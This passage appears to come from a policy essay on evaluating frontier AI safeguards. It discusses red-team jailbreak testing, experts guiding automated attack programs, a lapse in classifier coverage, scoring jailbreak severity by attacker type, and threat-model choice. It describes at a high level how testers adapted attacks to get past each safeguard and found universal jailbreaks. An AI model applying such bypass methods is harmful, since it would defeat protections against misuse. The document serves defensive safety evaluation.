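The August report also disclosed a gap that jailbreak testing would not have found. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the biological classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic found no evidence of misuse. Someone with that access would have had no classifier to beat, so guidance uplift against the classifier was irrelevant. For this kind of reason, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research centre GovAI, recommends assessing each major form of deployment separately. It also proposes "safeguard levels" that would show whether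 a deployment is adequate against different attackers.

Anthropic's work with government testers is the closest thing to an official test of an expert guiding automation. Anthropic gave the testers versions of its models that ranged from unprotected to fully protected, along with the classifier's scores, details of the safeguards and a list of known weaknesses. They could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to get past each safeguard in turn. They found several universal jailbreaks, including one by using automation to improve a weaker attack. Few outsiders would have this much information, so it is cautious to assume that a well-funded team could do as well. The results can't be used to estimate uplift, because Anthropic doesn't report how the automation would have done without the testers or how the testers would have done with less information.

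### From attack effort to risk

Clymer and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how a developer could use such results. The developer wants to show that novices pose an acceptably low risk. It uses a red team whose members are, on average, more skilled than those novices and at least as well resourced. The testers receive large bonuses for success and own no shares in the company, so they have no incentive to hold back. The developer records how long each tester takes to get answers to a set of harmful requests.

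If an attacker needs *r* answers and can make use of *Q* answers a day, the whole project takes

*r*/*Q* + E(*r*)

days, where E(*r*) is the time spent getting past the safeguards. Suppose a rival bookseller wants to publish a book of spoilers, needs the endings of 60 novels, and can write up three a day. With no safeguards, the project takes 20 days. If tests with people working by hand put E(*r*) at 90 days, it takes 110. If a guided program reduces E(*r*) to 30 days, it takes only 50.

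The extra time matters because some people give up. If 5% of rivals would persist for 110 days and 20% would persist for 50, the guided program quadruples the number who finish. A developer who tested only experts working by hand would then underestimate the risk fourfold, provided rivals can get the program and the guide. In this model, safeguards affect risk only through the time they add, and Clymer and colleagues warn that the model's inputs are highly uncertain.

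Account bans also add to E(*r*). In their design, a banned tester keeps the account but receives a time penalty based on a separate test of ban evasion. This keeps the main test running and still rewards attacks that are harder to detect, so it would suit a comparison of guided and unguided programs.

### Scoring a jailbreak by who can use it

A test may find a jailbreak that only some of the four attackers could have found or used. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks can be used to record these differences between attackers.

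A "novice" may lack expertise in cybersecurity or in language models, and Anthropic treats the two separately when scoring jailbreaks. The score for *capability gain* concerns cybersecurity expertise, and is highest for a jailbreak that produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts. It falls if the jailbreak produces many wrong answers that only an expert could sort out. The score for *ease of weaponization* concerns expertise with language models, and assumes the attacker already has the recipe for the jailbreak. A jailbreak can therefore be very useful to a security expert but too awkward for anyone who isn't also skilled with models.

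A capability gain of zero puts a jailbreak at the lowest level, whatever its other scores. Otherwise the total score sets a minimum level. Assessors can assign a higher one if, for example, no fix is likely soon or the jailbreak is much worse when combined with another known weakness.

Uplift estimates affect *discoverability* scores most directly, because the work needed to find a technique depends on the searcher's tools. A technique that takes months of specialist work scores zero. Suppose an expert working by hand needs three months to find a bookshop jailbreak, an expert guiding a program needs two days, and the program alone needs a week. Zero is then the right score only for the expert working by hand. Assessors could score discoverability separately for each attacker in the threat model and use the highest score among the attackers they consider plausible. They should do the same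 for ease of weaponization, since a program may be able to adapt a recipe that a novice could not.

### The strongest attacker or the most likely one

*Response to NIST RFI Feb 2024* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues for realistic simulation of "well-resourced, persistent, and highly motivated adversaries". This matters because a test against a weaker attacker can't show that a stronger one would fail, and attackers tend to get stronger while a model is in use.

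One argument for choosing the most likely attacker as the threat model is that overly cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no benefit, as Clymer and colleagues warn. Anthropic similarly rejected a reading of its own policy that would have required safeguards to be 100% effective or to cover every unlikely path. Also, if the strongest attacker breaks every version of a model, a yes-or-no test can't show that the latest safeguards are better than the previous ones.

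Evidence about real attackers doesn't settle the dispute. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to the broadcaster WDBO, the people responsible ranged from spyware vendors and politically motivated individuals to state-sponsored groups. So both weak and strong attackers exist. But Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they can't be used to estimate how common each type is. Skilled teams that avoid attention are also less likely to appear among them.

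The choice is also less stark than it looks, because strong attackers can equip weak ones. Suppose 1,000 customers each have a 0.1% chance of getting an ending by themselves, and five experts each have a 30% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. The customers can expect one success between them, and the experts 1.5. Now suppose an expert who succeeds has a 10% chance of posting the jailbreak online, where 400 of the customers would use it successfully. The chance that at least one expert posts it is

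1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 14%

so reuse adds about 56 expected successes, far more than everything else combined. If guiding a program raises each expert's chance from 30% to 45%, reuse adds about 82. The most likely attacker here is an ordinary customer, but the number who succeed depends mostly on what a few experts can find. A quick fix helps a lot. If the owner repairs the assistant after only 40 customers have used the jailbreak, reuse adds about 6 successes without guidance and 8 with it.

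If a model could contribute to a weapon, a single discovery can spread and the harm may be irreversible, so the developer should assume an expert attacker guiding automated tools unless a tight uplift estimate shows that the automated test is enough. The expert's assumed budget and access should still be plausible. A bookshop that would lose a few sales would do better to assume the most likely attacker, since money spent on simulating a state attacker would be wasted. Speed of repair matters in both cases. A month to respond may be fine for misuse that takes many months, but Clymer and colleagues leave open how to handle harms that need only a few answers from the model.

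### When an estimate expires

A new attacking model, safeguard or price can make an uplift estimate out of date. A stronger attacking model reduces the most a guide can add. When a price changes, evaluators usually only need to recalculate the estimate from the cost curves.

A new safeguard is more worrying. If it cuts the program's success rate from 50% to 5%, the most that guidance could add rises from 50 percentage points to 95. The safeguard may also defeat the strategies the program relies on while leaving a person free to think of others, so the developer should not assume that the old uplift still holds. Developers know least about what a guide could add just after improving a safeguard, when the automated results look best and may tempt them to skip the guided test.

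Safeguards can change much faster than anyone can run a trial with people. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it could train a new classifier on variations of a reported jailbreak in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one or two hours, though deployment might take days. In a test, this cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. A developer can't repeat a guided trial after every patch, but should repeat it when the unguided program's success rate changes by more than the safety margin or when the safeguard works in a new way.

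Events outside the company can also change what users get from a model. AISI's examples include new agent frameworks and new ways around safeguards. In its 2025 report, Anthropic promises to reassess at least once a year, and before it releases a significantly different model or offers a new kind of access. It also lists other warning signs, such as a black-market price for jailbreaks above its own bounty, and allows 30 days to investigate and act. A new automated attack method isn't listed by name, although it could count as a change to the threat model. AISI's February 2026 technique appeared nine months after that report, so a developer who waited for the annual review would have relied for three more months on estimates of how long people take to find a universal jailbreak by hand.
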